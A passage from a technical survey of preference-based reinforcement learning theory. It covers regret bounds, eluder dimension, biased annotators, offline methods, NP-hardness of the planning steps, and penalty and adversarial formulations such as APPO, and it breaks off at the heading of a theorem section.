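With high probability, the best policy $\pi^*$ always stays in the set, because its true win rate against every policy is at least one half and the widths cover the estimation errors.

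Let $\pi$ be a policy that PbOP plays, and let $W$ be the expected total width of the pair $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Since $\pi$ is in the set, its estimated probability of beating $\pi^*$ is at least $1/2 - W$. This estimate is within $W$ of the true probability, so $\pi^*$ beats $\pi$ with probability at most $1/2 + 2W$. Since $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are both in the set and PbOP plays the most uncertain pair, $W$ is at most the width of the pair played. The regret of an episode, counting both policies played, is therefore at most four times that width, and the lemma bounds the sum of these widths.

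The theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d_P H T \log(\mathcal{N}_P/\delta)} + \sqrt{d_f T \log(\mathcal{N}_f/\delta)},$$

up to logarithms. Here $d_P$ and $d_f$ are the eluder dimensions of the transition and preference classes, and $\mathcal{N}_P$ and $\mathcal{N}_f$ are their covering numbers, all at scale $1/T$. The first term contains $H$ because an episode adds one comparison but $2H$ transitions to the sums of widths.

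The rate omits large constants. Chen and colleagues set $\beta = 8\log(2T\mathcal{N}_f/\delta)$. With this value and $\delta = 0.05$, the argument above gives a regret bound for the one-parameter class with known transitions that exceeds $T$, the largest possible regret, until about 3 million episodes.

### How close the bound is to the best possible

Suppose that the transition probabilities are linear in $\tilde d_P$ known features and the preference function is linear in $\tilde d_f$. Both the eluder dimension and the logarithm of the covering number are then proportional to the number of features, up to logarithms, and the regret is at most of order

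$$\tilde d_P\sqrt{HT} + \tilde d_f\sqrt{T}.$$

Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than order $\tilde d_P\sqrt{T} + \tilde d_f\sqrt{T}$ on every such problem. They start from a different kind of feedback, where the learner sees a single success or failure $y$ at the end of each episode, with success probability $g(\tau)$. Such a learner can run any preference-based algorithm by playing the annotator itself. It runs both policies, reports the successful trajectory as the preferred one, and tosses a coin if both succeed or both fail. The first trajectory then wins with probability

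$$\frac{1 + g(\tau_1) - g(\tau_2)}{2},$$

which is a valid preference function. A preference-based algorithm with low regret would therefore give low regret for success-or-failure feedback too, and any lower bound for that problem carries over.

The lower bound for success-or-failure feedback combines two known results. The $\tilde d_P\sqrt{T}$ term comes from ordinary reinforcement learning with linear transitions. The $\tilde d_f\sqrt{T}$ term comes from linear bandits, by treating each trajectory as one option.

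The upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ in the transition term, a factor of 10 for episodes of 100 steps. Chen and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that the upper bound is the loose one, and that concentration inequalities that use the variance of the estimates might remove the factor. The lower bound in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* does contain a $\sqrt{H}$, but its setting allows the transitions to differ from step to step, so there is more to learn. That paper also works out its proof only for $H = 1$ and relies on standard constructions for longer episodes.

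### Comparing k trajectories at a time

The $k$-wise version, PbOP+, runs $k$ policies in each episode, and the annotator judges all $k(k-1)/2$ pairs separately. The algorithm picks the $k$ policies whose pairwise widths have the largest sum. The regret, now added up over all $k$ policies, is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d_P H k T \log(\mathcal{N}_P/\delta)} + \sqrt{d_f T \log(\mathcal{N}_f/\delta)}.$$

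A fair comparison fixes the total number of trajectories at $n$, so that $T = n/k$. Ignoring logarithms, the transition term becomes $\sqrt{d_P H n}$ and the preference term becomes $\sqrt{d_f n/k}$. Only the preference term improves, by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, because a trajectory contains $H$ transitions whatever the group size but takes part in $k-1$ judgements instead of one. Going from pairs to groups of eight halves the preference term.

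Larger groups make better use of trajectories, but not of human effort. Comparing a thousand trajectories takes 500 judgements in pairs and 3,500 in groups of eight. For the same number of judgements, the average regret per trajectory from the preference term is nearly the same for every $k$. Large groups are therefore worthwhile if running the system costs more than judging the results, as Chen and colleagues suggest it does for robots. For language models, judging usually costs more.

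### Neural networks can have a huge eluder dimension

The bound is useful only if the eluder dimension is small. For a neural network it can be huge, even with a single neuron.

The reward $r_w(\tau) = \max(0,\, 2\langle w, \phi(\tau)\rangle - 1)$ is one neuron with a fixed threshold and 24 adjustable weights $w$. There are 196,560 unit vectors in 24 dimensions such that any two are at least 60 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is at most 1/2. If these vectors are both the features of 196,560 trajectories and the possible weights, each setting of the weights gives a reward of 1 to exactly one trajectory and 0 to all the others.

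The learner can compare the trajectories one by one with a reference whose features, and therefore reward, are zero. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the rewarded trajectory beats the reference 73% of the time and each of the others does so 50% of the time. At each step, the reward function that favours the next trajectory and one that favours any later trajectory make identical predictions for all earlier comparisons, but their predictions for the next comparison differ by 0.23. The eluder dimension is therefore at least 196,559 at any scale below 0.23.

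The covering number does not reflect this, because its logarithm is only of order $24\log(1/\epsilon)$. An offline learner whose data cover the right trajectory can do well with this class. The number of such vectors also grows exponentially with the dimension, so the problem is far worse for a neuron with a few hundred inputs.

The problem in this example really is hard, because if these are the only trajectories available, a learner gets no useful information until it happens to try the rewarded one, which takes tens of thousands of episodes on average. Learning from human preferences is probably easier, because annotators usually prefer a partly correct answer to a useless one, and a learner can follow such differences towards better responses. The theorem doesn't reflect this because it has to hold for the worst function in the class.

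The guarantee for PbOP still holds when the class consists of neural networks, but for most networks the theorem doesn't show that the bound is smaller than $T$. The dimension is useful mainly for linear functions of fixed features, and for generalised linear functions if the link isn't too flat.

### When the labels are biased

PbOP assumes that every label comes from the same preference function. In the 2026 work on multi-source imperfect preferences, the learner receives $q$ labels for each comparison, each from a different annotator or reward model. Each source may deviate from the ideal preference probabilities, but its total deviation over all $T$ episodes must not exceed a budget $\omega$.

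One side of each comparison always comes from a fixed reference policy. The algorithm therefore doesn't need a set of policies or a most uncertain pair, and simply plays the policy with the highest optimistic probability of beating the reference. It gives less weight to comparisons about which the plausible preference functions disagree strongly, since a biased label can do the most damage there. The regret is the shortfall in the probability of beating the reference, and it is at most of order

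$$\sqrt{\frac{d_f T\log(\mathcal{N}_f/\delta)}{q}} + \omega(d_f + d_P) + \sqrt{d_P H T\log(\mathcal{N}_P/\delta)},$$

up to logarithms and a small error from subsampling old data. Additional sources reduce only the first term. They all judge the same two trajectories, so they add nothing about the transitions.

When the transitions are known, and leaving out the class complexities, the regret bound is $\sqrt{T/q} + \omega$ for $T$ episodes and $q$ sources, where $\omega$ measures the sources' bias. With 10,000 episodes and four sources, $\sqrt{T/q}$ is 50, so the bias term is the larger one once $\omega$ exceeds 50. An optimistic learner that pools the labels and ignores the bias can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt{T}$, which is 5,000 at $\omega = 50$.

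No algorithm can avoid the dependence on $\omega$. Suppose that one of two actions beats the reference with probability $1/2 + \omega/T$ and the other with probability $1/2$, but every source answers by tossing a fair coin. These answers stay within the budget, and the learner can't tell which action is better. In one of the two cases, it loses at least $\omega/2$ on average.

The budget is a strong assumption, because real biases tend to persist. If a source favours long answers by one percentage point in every episode, $\omega$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the average regret never goes to zero. The remaining regret may still be acceptable if the bias is small. A weak reference causes a separate problem. Two good policies may both beat it almost every time, so the regret is tiny even if their rewards differ considerably.

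### Narrowing the search with existing trajectories

An untrained robot can damage itself while exploring, so a developer may want to use existing trajectories. Two recent methods do this with policy sets like PbOP's.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, consider $n$ unlabelled trajectories and a budget of $N$ questions to the annotator. Their theoretical algorithm forms a confidence set of rewards. For each reward in it, the algorithm finds the policy with the best pessimistic value, where the pessimism covers what the data leave uncertain about the transitions. From these policies it picks the two whose difference in value the plausible rewards disagree about most. The expected loss of the final policy is at most of order

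$$\sqrt{\frac{C\log(n|\mathcal{Q}||\Pi|)}{n(1-\gamma)^2}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, d\log(N|\Delta\mathcal{R}|)}{N(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Here $C$ measures how well the data cover the relevant states and actions. The classes of value functions, policies and reward differences have sizes $|\mathcal{Q}|$, $|\Pi|$ and $|\Delta\mathcal{R}|$, and $d$ is the eluder dimension of the class of reward differences. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the length of an episode. Asking the annotator more questions reduces only the second term. If the dataset covers good behaviour poorly, the first term stays large whatever the annotator answers.

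The theorem covers an algorithm that draws new trajectories from the two chosen policies. In the experiments, Yang and colleagues instead trained several reward and value functions and picked two existing trajectories on which these functions disagreed. With ten questions per task on simulated robot-arm tasks, this scored 65.3 on average, against 57.0 for the best earlier method. In a separate test of how to choose questions, picking pairs on which the reward models disagreed did worse than random choice on four of seven tasks, while OPRIDE did better than both on all seven. This supports the idea behind the policy set, that a learner should ask only about differences that could change which policy is best.

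The scores don't measure preference learning alone, however. On the object-pushing task, the same offline algorithm scored 57.5 with a reward of zero everywhere and 59.1 with OPRIDE.

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) starts from $n$ demonstrations by an expert. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, first imitates the expert and estimates the transitions. It then keeps every policy whose distribution over trajectories is close in Hellinger distance to that of the imitation policy. Online, it considers only policies from this set. Much as PbOP does, it discards those that others clearly beat and compares the most uncertain remaining pair.

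The setting is tabular, with a reward that is linear in known features of the trajectory. The regret over $T$ episodes is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T\log\left(1 + \frac{T}{n}\right)} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{n\gamma_{\min}}},$$

leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. Here $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which the expert visits any state and action that it visits at all at a given step. For 10,000 episodes, the first term is about 215 with 100 demonstrations, 83 with 10,000, and 10 with a million. For fixed $T$ it goes to zero as $n$ grows.

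This limit is a modest result because the theorem assumes that the expert follows the optimal policy, so imitation alone would solve the problem with enough demonstrations. If the expert is not optimal, the best policy may lie outside the initial set, and then no comparison can lead the learner to it.

The initial set is also much larger in theory than its $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate for large $n$ suggests, because the radius that Macuglia and colleagues derive has a large constant. For ten states, four actions, ten steps, $\gamma_{\min} = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 100,000 demonstrations, the radius is about 5.9. The Hellinger distance never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, so this set excludes no policy.

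In experiments on two small discrete problems and two simulated robots, BRIDGE had lower regret than either imitation or online preference learning alone. The results were sensitive to the radius, because a large radius hardly narrowed the search and one that was too small could exclude the best policy.

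## Why are the resulting optimisation problems hard to solve?

FREEHAND and PbOP need few comparisons, but each includes a planning step that nobody knows how to carry out efficiently for general function classes. When the transitions are unknown, FREEHAND has to find

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \left\{ J(\pi; r, P) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)] \right\},$$

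where $J(\pi; r, P)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$ and transitions $P$, and $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{P}$ are the confidence sets for rewards and transitions.

PbOP searches for a pair of policies. Let $U_t(\pi, \pi')$ be the expected total width $w_t + b_t + b_t$ when one trajectory comes from $\pi$ and the other from $\pi'$, under the estimated transitions. In episode $t$ the learner solves

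$$\max_{\pi_1, \pi_2} U_t(\pi_1, \pi_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\pi_0} \left\{ \mathbb{E}\big[\hat f_t(\tau_i, \tau_0)\big] + U_t(\pi_i, \pi_0) \right\} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \;\text{ for } i = 1, 2,$$

where $\tau_i$ comes from $\pi_i$ and $\tau_0$ from $\pi_0$. Each width inside $U_t$ is itself the solution of a maximisation over the confidence set. These formulas contain several separate difficulties, and removing one of them leaves the others in place.

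### The set of plausible rewards is not convex

The level set $\mathcal{R}$ is convex for linear rewards but generally not for neural networks of a fixed size. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, but a network of the same size usually can't represent the average of two networks' outputs.

This can mislead a solver even when the network has a single unknown weight $w$. Suppose each response has two known features and its reward is

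$$r_w(\tau) = \max(0, w x_1) + \max(0, -w x_2).$$

Response X has features (0, 0), Y has (1, 1) and Z has (2, 0), so their rewards are 0, $|w|$ and $\max(0, 2w)$. Annotators prefer Y to X in 70 of 100 comparisons. The earlier calculation for the same counts, with a slack of 2, gives $|w|$ between 0.42 and 1.30. The plausible weights therefore form two separate intervals, one positive and one negative.

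A pessimistic learner with X as its reference needs the lowest plausible reward of Z. This is 0, because every weight in the negative interval gives Z a reward of 0. A typical solver instead starts at a best-fitting weight, say 0.85, and lowers it until it reaches the edge of the positive interval at 0.42, where Z has a reward of 0.84. The worst case for Y is 0.42, so the learner should choose Y, but the solver's answer leads it to choose Z. If the true weight is −0.85, the learner loses 0.85 in reward by choosing Z.

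With one weight, we can check both intervals. With 20 such weights, there can be about a million separate regions, and a large reward model has billions of weights.

### Errors in the inner problem

If the solver stops too early when training an ordinary reward model, an engineer can measure on held-out data how much worse the model is. A search for the worst case has no such check, because any reward function the solver finds proves only that the worst case is at least that bad.

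If the solver misses a policy's worst case, it overestimates that policy's score, and the search over policies favours the ones it overestimates. Suppose one policy has a true worst-case score of 0.5 and a thousand others have a score of 0. If the solver has an independent 1% chance of overestimating each policy's score by more than 0.5, there is a 99.996% chance that at least one of the thousand appears to beat the best policy's true score. A solver that is accurate for 99% of policies is therefore not accurate enough. Replacing the constraint with a penalty may not help, because the two problems can have different solutions for non-convex classes.

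Unknown transitions make the inner problem harder. The learner can combine the two minimisations into one over pairs $(r, P)$, but the expected reward is generally not convex in the transition model $P$, because the probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities. The learner also can't find the worst model by working backwards one state at a time, because the slack limits the total loss of fit across all the states at a step, so a poor fit in one state leaves less slack for the others.

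The outer maximisation has a simpler shape. With known transitions, we can describe a policy by the probability it gives to each trajectory. The expected reward under any fixed $r$ is linear in these probabilities, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so a learner that could compute the worst case exactly could in principle reach the best policy through gradual improvements. In practice, there are too many probabilities to do this.

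### Policies that depend on the whole history

The policies that Zhan and colleagues search over can depend on the whole history of an episode. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the last decision alone has

$$(10 \times 4)^9 \times 10 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{15}$$

possible histories. Storing one byte for each would take about 2.6 million gigabytes. A deterministic Markov policy for the same problem is a table with 100 entries.

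The offline problem becomes manageable if rewards are additive. The expected reward then depends only on the probability of each state and action at each step, which is 400 numbers here. With known transitions and a convex reward class, FREEHAND's planning step is a concave maximisation over these 400 numbers, and standard solvers can handle it. (The best policy may have to randomise. If one plausible reward function favours the first of two actions and another favours the second by the same amount, the best worst case comes from choosing each half the time.)

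Without such structure, planning can be hard even for a learner that already knows the reward. One example uses a logical formula with $H$ variables, written as a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_4$ is false or $x_7$ is true". At each step the learner sets one variable to true or false. The reward is 1 if the final assignment satisfies every clause, and 0 otherwise. A small neural network can compute this reward.

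Suppose the reward class contains only this function. The confidence set then has one member and the comparisons are irrelevant, but FREEHAND still has to find the policy with the highest reward, which means finding an assignment that satisfies the formula, if one exists. This is 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The argument applies to any method guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for arbitrary trajectory rewards, whether the feedback consists of comparisons or numbers. Finding the response that a reward model scores highest is the same kind of problem. Developers of language models avoid it by improving a policy gradually, without a guarantee that the result is the best.

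### A constraint for every rival policy

PbOP has to check each policy against every possible rival. Even if we consider only deterministic Markov policies, the 10-state example has $4^{100}$ (about $10^{60}$) rivals.

The learner doesn't have to test a candidate policy against every rival, because a candidate that passes the test against its toughest rival passes against all of them. But finding that rival is a planning problem in which the objective depends on whole trajectories, and the learner has to solve it for each candidate it considers. If the solver misses the toughest rival, a bad policy can stay in the set. The regret proof then fails, because it relies on every policy in the set having an estimated chance of nearly one half of beating the best policy.

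Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PbOP is computationally inefficient and attribute this to feedback that depends on the whole trajectory. They suggest looking for an efficient algorithm in a more restricted setting. Assuming additive rewards would not be enough, though, because choosing the most informative pair of policies can be hard even when rewards are additive and linear.

### Linear rewards do not remove the difficulty

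Kang and Oh discuss two earlier online algorithms for linear rewards, published in 2023 and 2024, that both require the learner to solve

$$\max_{\pi, \pi'} \left\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[\phi(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi'}[\phi(\tau)] \right\rVert_{\Sigma}$$

for some positive definite matrix $\Sigma$. The solution is the pair of policies whose expected features differ most. Kang and Oh call this problem intractable, though they don't prove it.

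With linear rewards, exploration is hard to optimise because the learner maximises a norm of the expected features, which is a convex function and can have many local maxima. The pessimistic score avoids this problem because it is an estimate minus a norm, which is concave in the expected features.

For example, suppose four responses have features (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. The best pair to compare is the first two responses, which are a distance of 10 apart. A gradual search that starts with the last two, which are 6 apart, stops there because mixing a little of any other response into either policy reduces the distance.

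Checking all the pairs of four responses is easy, but the number of candidates grows exponentially in longer problems. We can prove that the exact problem is NP-hard by a reduction from max-cut, which is the problem of dividing $H$ points, some of which are joined by lines, into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups.

Suppose that at step $h$ the learner puts vertex $h$ of a graph in one of two groups ($a_h = 1$ or $a_h = -1$). For each edge between vertices $i$ and $j$, define a feature equal to $a_i - a_j$. With $\Sigma$ equal to the identity, the largest possible squared distance between the expected features of two policies is 16 times the maximum number of edges between the two groups. The distance is largest when one policy produces the best division and the other produces the same division with the groups swapped. An algorithm that always found the best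 pair of policies would therefore solve max-cut, which is NP-hard. This example has only two actions, deterministic transitions and features that add up over the steps.

But the learner may not need the best pair. A random division cuts half the lines on average, which gives at least 71% of the largest distance if the second policy swaps the groups. In a regret proof like PbOP's, using a pair with 71% of the largest width would increase the bound by a factor of only about 1.4. The NP-hardness of the exact problem therefore doesn't rule out efficient exploration with linear rewards.

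### What a regression oracle can do

The width for a single pair of trajectories is much easier to compute than the best pair of policies. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner has an oracle for weighted least squares. This oracle is a subroutine that takes a list of weighted examples and returns the function in the class with the smallest weighted squared error.

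To find the highest plausible prediction at a point, the learner can add an artificial example there with a target that is too high. As the weight of this example increases, the prediction at the point rises and the fit to the real data gets worse. For a convex class, a binary search finds the weight at which the fit has worsened by the amount the confidence set allows. The prediction at that weight is the highest plausible one. A target that is too low gives the lowest plausible prediction, and the difference between the two is the width.

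For a precision of $\alpha$, this takes on the order of $\log(1/\alpha)$ oracle calls if the class is convex. Non-convex classes need a different search, which takes on the order of $\log(1/\alpha)/\alpha^2$ calls. At $\alpha = 0.01$, these are about 5 and 46,000 calls, ignoring constants. Over $T$ rounds with $A$ actions, the algorithm of Foster and colleagues makes on the order of $AT$ calls if the class is convex and $AT^3$ otherwise, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 actions and 1,000 rounds, that is about 10,000 calls for a convex class and 10 billion for a non-convex one.

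Foster and colleagues state these results for contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a situation, takes one action and observes a numerical reward. The width calculation uses only the regression problem, so it also works for PbOP, which fits its preference function by least squares. A learner choosing between 16 responses to one prompt needs only 120 widths, one for each pair.

Planning over many steps makes the search much larger. With 4 actions and 10 steps, there are about a million action sequences and so about 550 billion pairs to search, even if the transitions are deterministic. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this search by planning backwards with one width per state and action, but PbOP's preference width is defined for a pair of complete trajectories and generally can't be split by step.

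A second algorithm by Foster and colleagues shows how much the per-step structure helps. It explores optimistically over many steps with general value functions, and finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best using a number of regression calls polynomial in $1/\epsilon$. It assumes that the learner sees a reward at every step and that each observation determines which of a small number of hidden states the system is in, though the learner doesn't know the mapping from observations to states. The value class must also satisfy a strong completeness condition.

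The oracle is also an assumption, because even simple regression may be intractable for a general function class, as Kong, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*. They therefore measure computation by the number of oracle calls, which separates the computation used by the learning algorithm from that used to fit a function. Their method for ordinary rewards computes a new policy only when recent data are informative enough. This reduces the number of calls from at least polynomial in $T$ to polynomial in $\log T$, the horizon and the complexity of the class.

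Counts of oracle calls are comparable only if the oracles solve the same kind of problem. Kong and colleagues contrast algorithms that call a regression oracle with an earlier one whose oracle solves a nested optimisation problem. A regression oracle for neural networks is a reasonable assumption in practice, because engineers routinely train networks to a low error. But assuming an oracle that finds PbOP's best pair of policies would leave the main difficulty unsolved.

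### What theorists have proved to be hard

The arguments from 3-SAT and max-cut show that particular planning problems are NP-hard in the worst case. The max-cut argument leaves open whether a different learning algorithm could avoid the planning problem. For ordinary rewards, some published hardness results apply to one algorithm and others to every algorithm.

*On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (Dann, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) studies OLIVE, an optimistic algorithm that eliminates value functions inconsistent with its data. The paper calls an algorithm oracle-efficient if it needs only polynomially many basic operations and calls to oracles for classification, linear programming and least squares. OLIVE needs few samples, but the paper proves that it is not oracle-efficient unless P = NP. All three oracles are easy to run in a tabular problem, but OLIVE's optimisation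 step is NP-hard even there. Other algorithms solve tabular problems efficiently, so the hardness comes from OLIVE rather than from the learning problem.

Using a confidence set does not always prevent efficient computation. The same paper gives an oracle-efficient algorithm, VALOR, for problems whose hidden state changes deterministically. VALOR uses a kind of confidence set, the value functions that agree with earlier data. When it reaches a state, it computes the highest and lowest values these functions give that state, and it explores further only if the two differ. These optimisations are manageable because the objective and constraints are linear in the value function and VALOR considers one state at a time.

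A stronger result covers every algorithm. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) consider problems with deterministic transitions and two or three actions, in which the optimal value functions are linear in $d$ known features. Earlier work had shown that a number of samples polynomial in $d$ is enough to find a near-optimal policy. Kane and colleagues prove that, unless NP = RP, no randomised algorithm can find a policy within 1/4 of the best in time polynomial in $d$, even if it can query the reward and next state for any state and action. (RP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with one-sided error, and most computer scientists believe it is smaller than NP.)

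The proof turns a logical formula with at most one solution into a reinforcement learning problem. Each state is an assignment of true or false to all the variables, together with a clause that the assignment doesn't satisfy. The three actions flip the three variables in that clause. At least one of these flips must bring the assignment closer to the solution, because the solution satisfies the clause and the current assignment doesn't. A learner that reaches the solution gets a large reward, but one that runs out of steps gets a reward so rarely that a polynomial-time algorithm will almost certainly never see one. Finding a good policy therefore means solving the formula.

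Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, strengthened this result. They showed that the running time must be exponential in the number of features and the horizon, under the stronger assumption that randomised algorithms take exponential time to solve 3-SAT.

Both papers concern ordinary rewards, but their conclusion extends to comparisons on the same problems. A learner that sees rewards can use them to generate comparisons itself, as in Chen and colleagues' reduction from success-or-failure feedback. An efficient algorithm for solving these problems from comparisons whose probabilities are linear in the difference in reward would therefore also give an efficient way to solve them from rewards. This doesn't rule out efficient preference-based learning in general. The guarantees of FREEHAND and PbOP assume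 a suitable class of reward or preference functions, not optimal values that are linear in known features, so a more restricted class could still allow efficient learning. OLIVE's hardness result doesn't extend to FREEHAND and PbOP, because it concerns a step that they don't use.

These are also worst-case results for a learner with no prior information about where good solutions lie. Training a language model starts from a pre-trained base model, which can make the search far easier. If the base model produces a good response once in a thousand attempts, a few thousand samples will almost certainly include one, while the same number of random token strings almost never would. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies the base model's computational role in exploration.

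## Can a penalty or an adversarial game replace the confidence set?

A learner can drop the confidence set and instead penalise reward functions that fit the comparisons badly. With a suitable penalty, the loss still shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. But the right weight for the penalty depends on how well the data cover the target policy, which the learner doesn't know. With neural networks, each step is also still a non-convex minimisation.

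### The Lagrangian version of FREEHAND

Zhan and colleagues describe such a penalty in an appendix. Let

$$L(r) = \frac{\ell(\hat r) - \ell(r)}{N}$$

be the excess loss of a reward function $r$, which measures how much worse it explains the average comparison than the best-fitting one. FREEHAND's constraint is $L(r) \le \zeta/N$. The Lagrangian version removes the constraint and solves

$$\max_\pi \min_r \left\{ D_r(\pi) + \lambda L(r) \right\}$$

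for some weight $\lambda$. (Zhan and colleagues multiply the total loss instead of the average, which only rescales $\lambda$.)

They suggest alternating small gradient steps on the policy and the reward function. To update the policy, the learner runs it and makes the sampled actions more likely in proportion to the reward. To update the reward function, the learner draws a trajectory from the policy, a trajectory from the reference and a labelled comparison from the dataset. It then lowers the reward of the policy's trajectory, raises the reward of the reference's trajectory and improves the fit to the comparison. These steps are routine with neural networks if the learner can run the policy, which only requires generating more text for a language model but takes a simulator or real trials for a robot.

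Zhan and colleagues give no theorem or experiment for this version and rely on the success of a similar relaxation in ordinary offline reinforcement learning. The gradient steps may never converge. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to maximise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimise it. The solution is $x = y = 0$, but each simultaneous gradient step of size 0.1 moves the players further from it. After 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as when they started.

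### Why a penalty is not equivalent to a constraint

Even an exact solution to the penalised problem can differ from the solution to the constrained problem. Suppose the class contains three reward functions, the constraint allows an excess loss of at most 1, and the learner wants the worst-case value of one policy.

| Reward function | Excess loss | Value of the policy | Value plus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
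| $r_1$ | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $r_2$ | 1 | 0.9 | $0.9 + \lambda$ |
| $r_3$ | 2 | 0 | $2\lambda$ |

The constraint rules out $r_3$, so the worst case is 0.9, under $r_2$. The penalised problem selects the reward function with the smallest entry in the last column. For $r_2$ to beat $r_1$, $\lambda$ must be below 0.1, and for it to beat $r_3$, $\lambda$ must be above 0.9, so no weight selects $r_2$. Any weight below 0.5 selects $r_3$, which the constraint excludes, and any weight above 0.5 selects the best-fitting function, $r_1$, which removes the pessimism.

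Subtracting $\lambda$ times the allowed loss from the smallest entry gives a lower bound on the constrained worst case. The best such bound is 0.5, at $\lambda = 0.5$, which is 0.4 below the constrained worst case of 0.9. This difference is called the duality gap, and it can change which policy the learner chooses. If a second policy has a value of 0.7 under all three reward functions, the constrained method selects the first policy, by 0.9 to 0.7. But a learner that ranks policies by their best lower bounds selects the second, by 0.7 to 0.5, and so does the penalised method with any fixed weight below 0.35.

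The gap arises because the class is not convex. A convex class would also contain the average of $r_1$ and $r_3$, which gives the policy a value of 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the log-likelihood is concave in the rewards, so the excess loss of this average would be at most 1. The constrained worst case would then also be at most 0.5, and the gap would disappear.

### APPO: a game between a policy and a reward function

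Kang and Oh use a different penalty in their algorithm APPO (Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization). They assume that a trajectory's reward is the sum of its per-step rewards and that one policy, $\mu$, produced all the trajectories. The learner has $N$ labelled pairs and $n$ unlabelled pairs.

They describe learning as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The leader chooses a policy $\pi$ to maximise its advantage over $\mu$. The follower then chooses a reward function that minimises $D_r(\pi) + \lambda E(r)$, where

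$$E(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau, \tau' \sim \mu}\left| u(\tau) - u(\tau') \right| \quad \text{with } u = r - \hat r.$$

This penalty measures how much $r$ differs from the fitted reward $\hat r$ on pairs like those in the data. The learner needs the labels only to fit $\hat r$, so it can estimate $E(r)$ from unlabelled trajectories.

Kang and Oh explain that using the excess loss $L(r)$ as the penalty, with no multiplier, gives no statistical guarantee. For example, suppose $\mu$ produces responses A and B equally often, and annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time. With unlimited comparisons, the fitted reward correctly rates A 0.85 higher than B. If the follower lowers A's relative reward slightly, the advantage of a policy that favours A falls in proportion to the change, while $L(r)$ rises only with its square. The follower therefore always benefits from a small departure from the true reward.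 With a weight of 1, the leader's best policy picks A only about 55% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.38 lower than if it always picked A. More comparisons can't reduce this loss, because the fitted reward is already exact.

The absolute loss removes this problem. Changing A's relative reward by $\Delta$ lowers the advantage of any policy by at most $|\Delta|/2$ and raises $E(r)$ by $|\Delta|/2$. With any weight above 1, the follower's best response is to keep the fitted reward, and the leader always picks A.

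The follower still departs from $\hat r$ where there is little data. Suppose a policy always produces one response, which makes up a share $p$ of the data, and the class allows any rewards. Lowering that response's reward by one unit reduces the policy's advantage by $1-p$ and raises the penalty $\lambda E(r)$ by $2\lambda p(1-p)$, so the follower lowers the reward exactly when $p < 1/(2\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 50$, APPO's follower does this for any response that makes up less than 1% of the data.

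This rule doesn't depend on the number of comparisons. A confidence set shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but at $\lambda = 50$ APPO would still treat a response with a 0.5% share as unreliable after a million comparisons. It would treat one with a 2% share as reliable after 100 comparisons, when that response had appeared only about four times.

### Replacing rewards with value functions

To compute $D_r(\pi)$ directly, the learner would have to run $\pi$. Kang and Oh avoid this with a standard identity, the performance difference lemma:

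$$D_r(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{(s_h, a_h) \sim \mu}\left[ Q_h(s_h, \pi) - Q_h(s_h, a_h) \right].$$

Here $Q_h(s,a)$ is the expected reward under $r$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, and $Q_h(s, \pi)$ is its average over the actions $\pi$ would take. The states and actions on the right come from $\mu$, so the learner can estimate the sum from its dataset.

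The follower can then choose a value function $f$ instead of a reward function. Each $f$ determines a reward, because the reward at a step is the value now minus the expected value at the next step:

$$r^f_h(s,a) = f_h(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[ f_{h+1}(s', \pi) \right].$$

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Fit $\hat r$ to the labelled comparisons and a transition model to the unlabelled trajectories, both by maximum likelihood. Start from the policy $\pi^1$ that chooses every action with equal probability.
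2. In round $k$, find the value function $f^k$ that minimises the estimate of $D_r(\pi^k) + \lambda E(r)$, with $r = r^f$ and the fitted transition model in place of the true one.
3. Set $\pi^{k+1}(a \mid s)$ proportional to $\pi^k(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta f^k(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
4. After $K$ rounds, return the mixture that picks one of the $K$ policies at random at the start of each episode.

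The policy changes gradually. With $\eta = 0.1$, if $f^k$ assigns one action a value 1 higher than another, the odds of choosing it over the other rise by about 10%.

### The theorem and its proof

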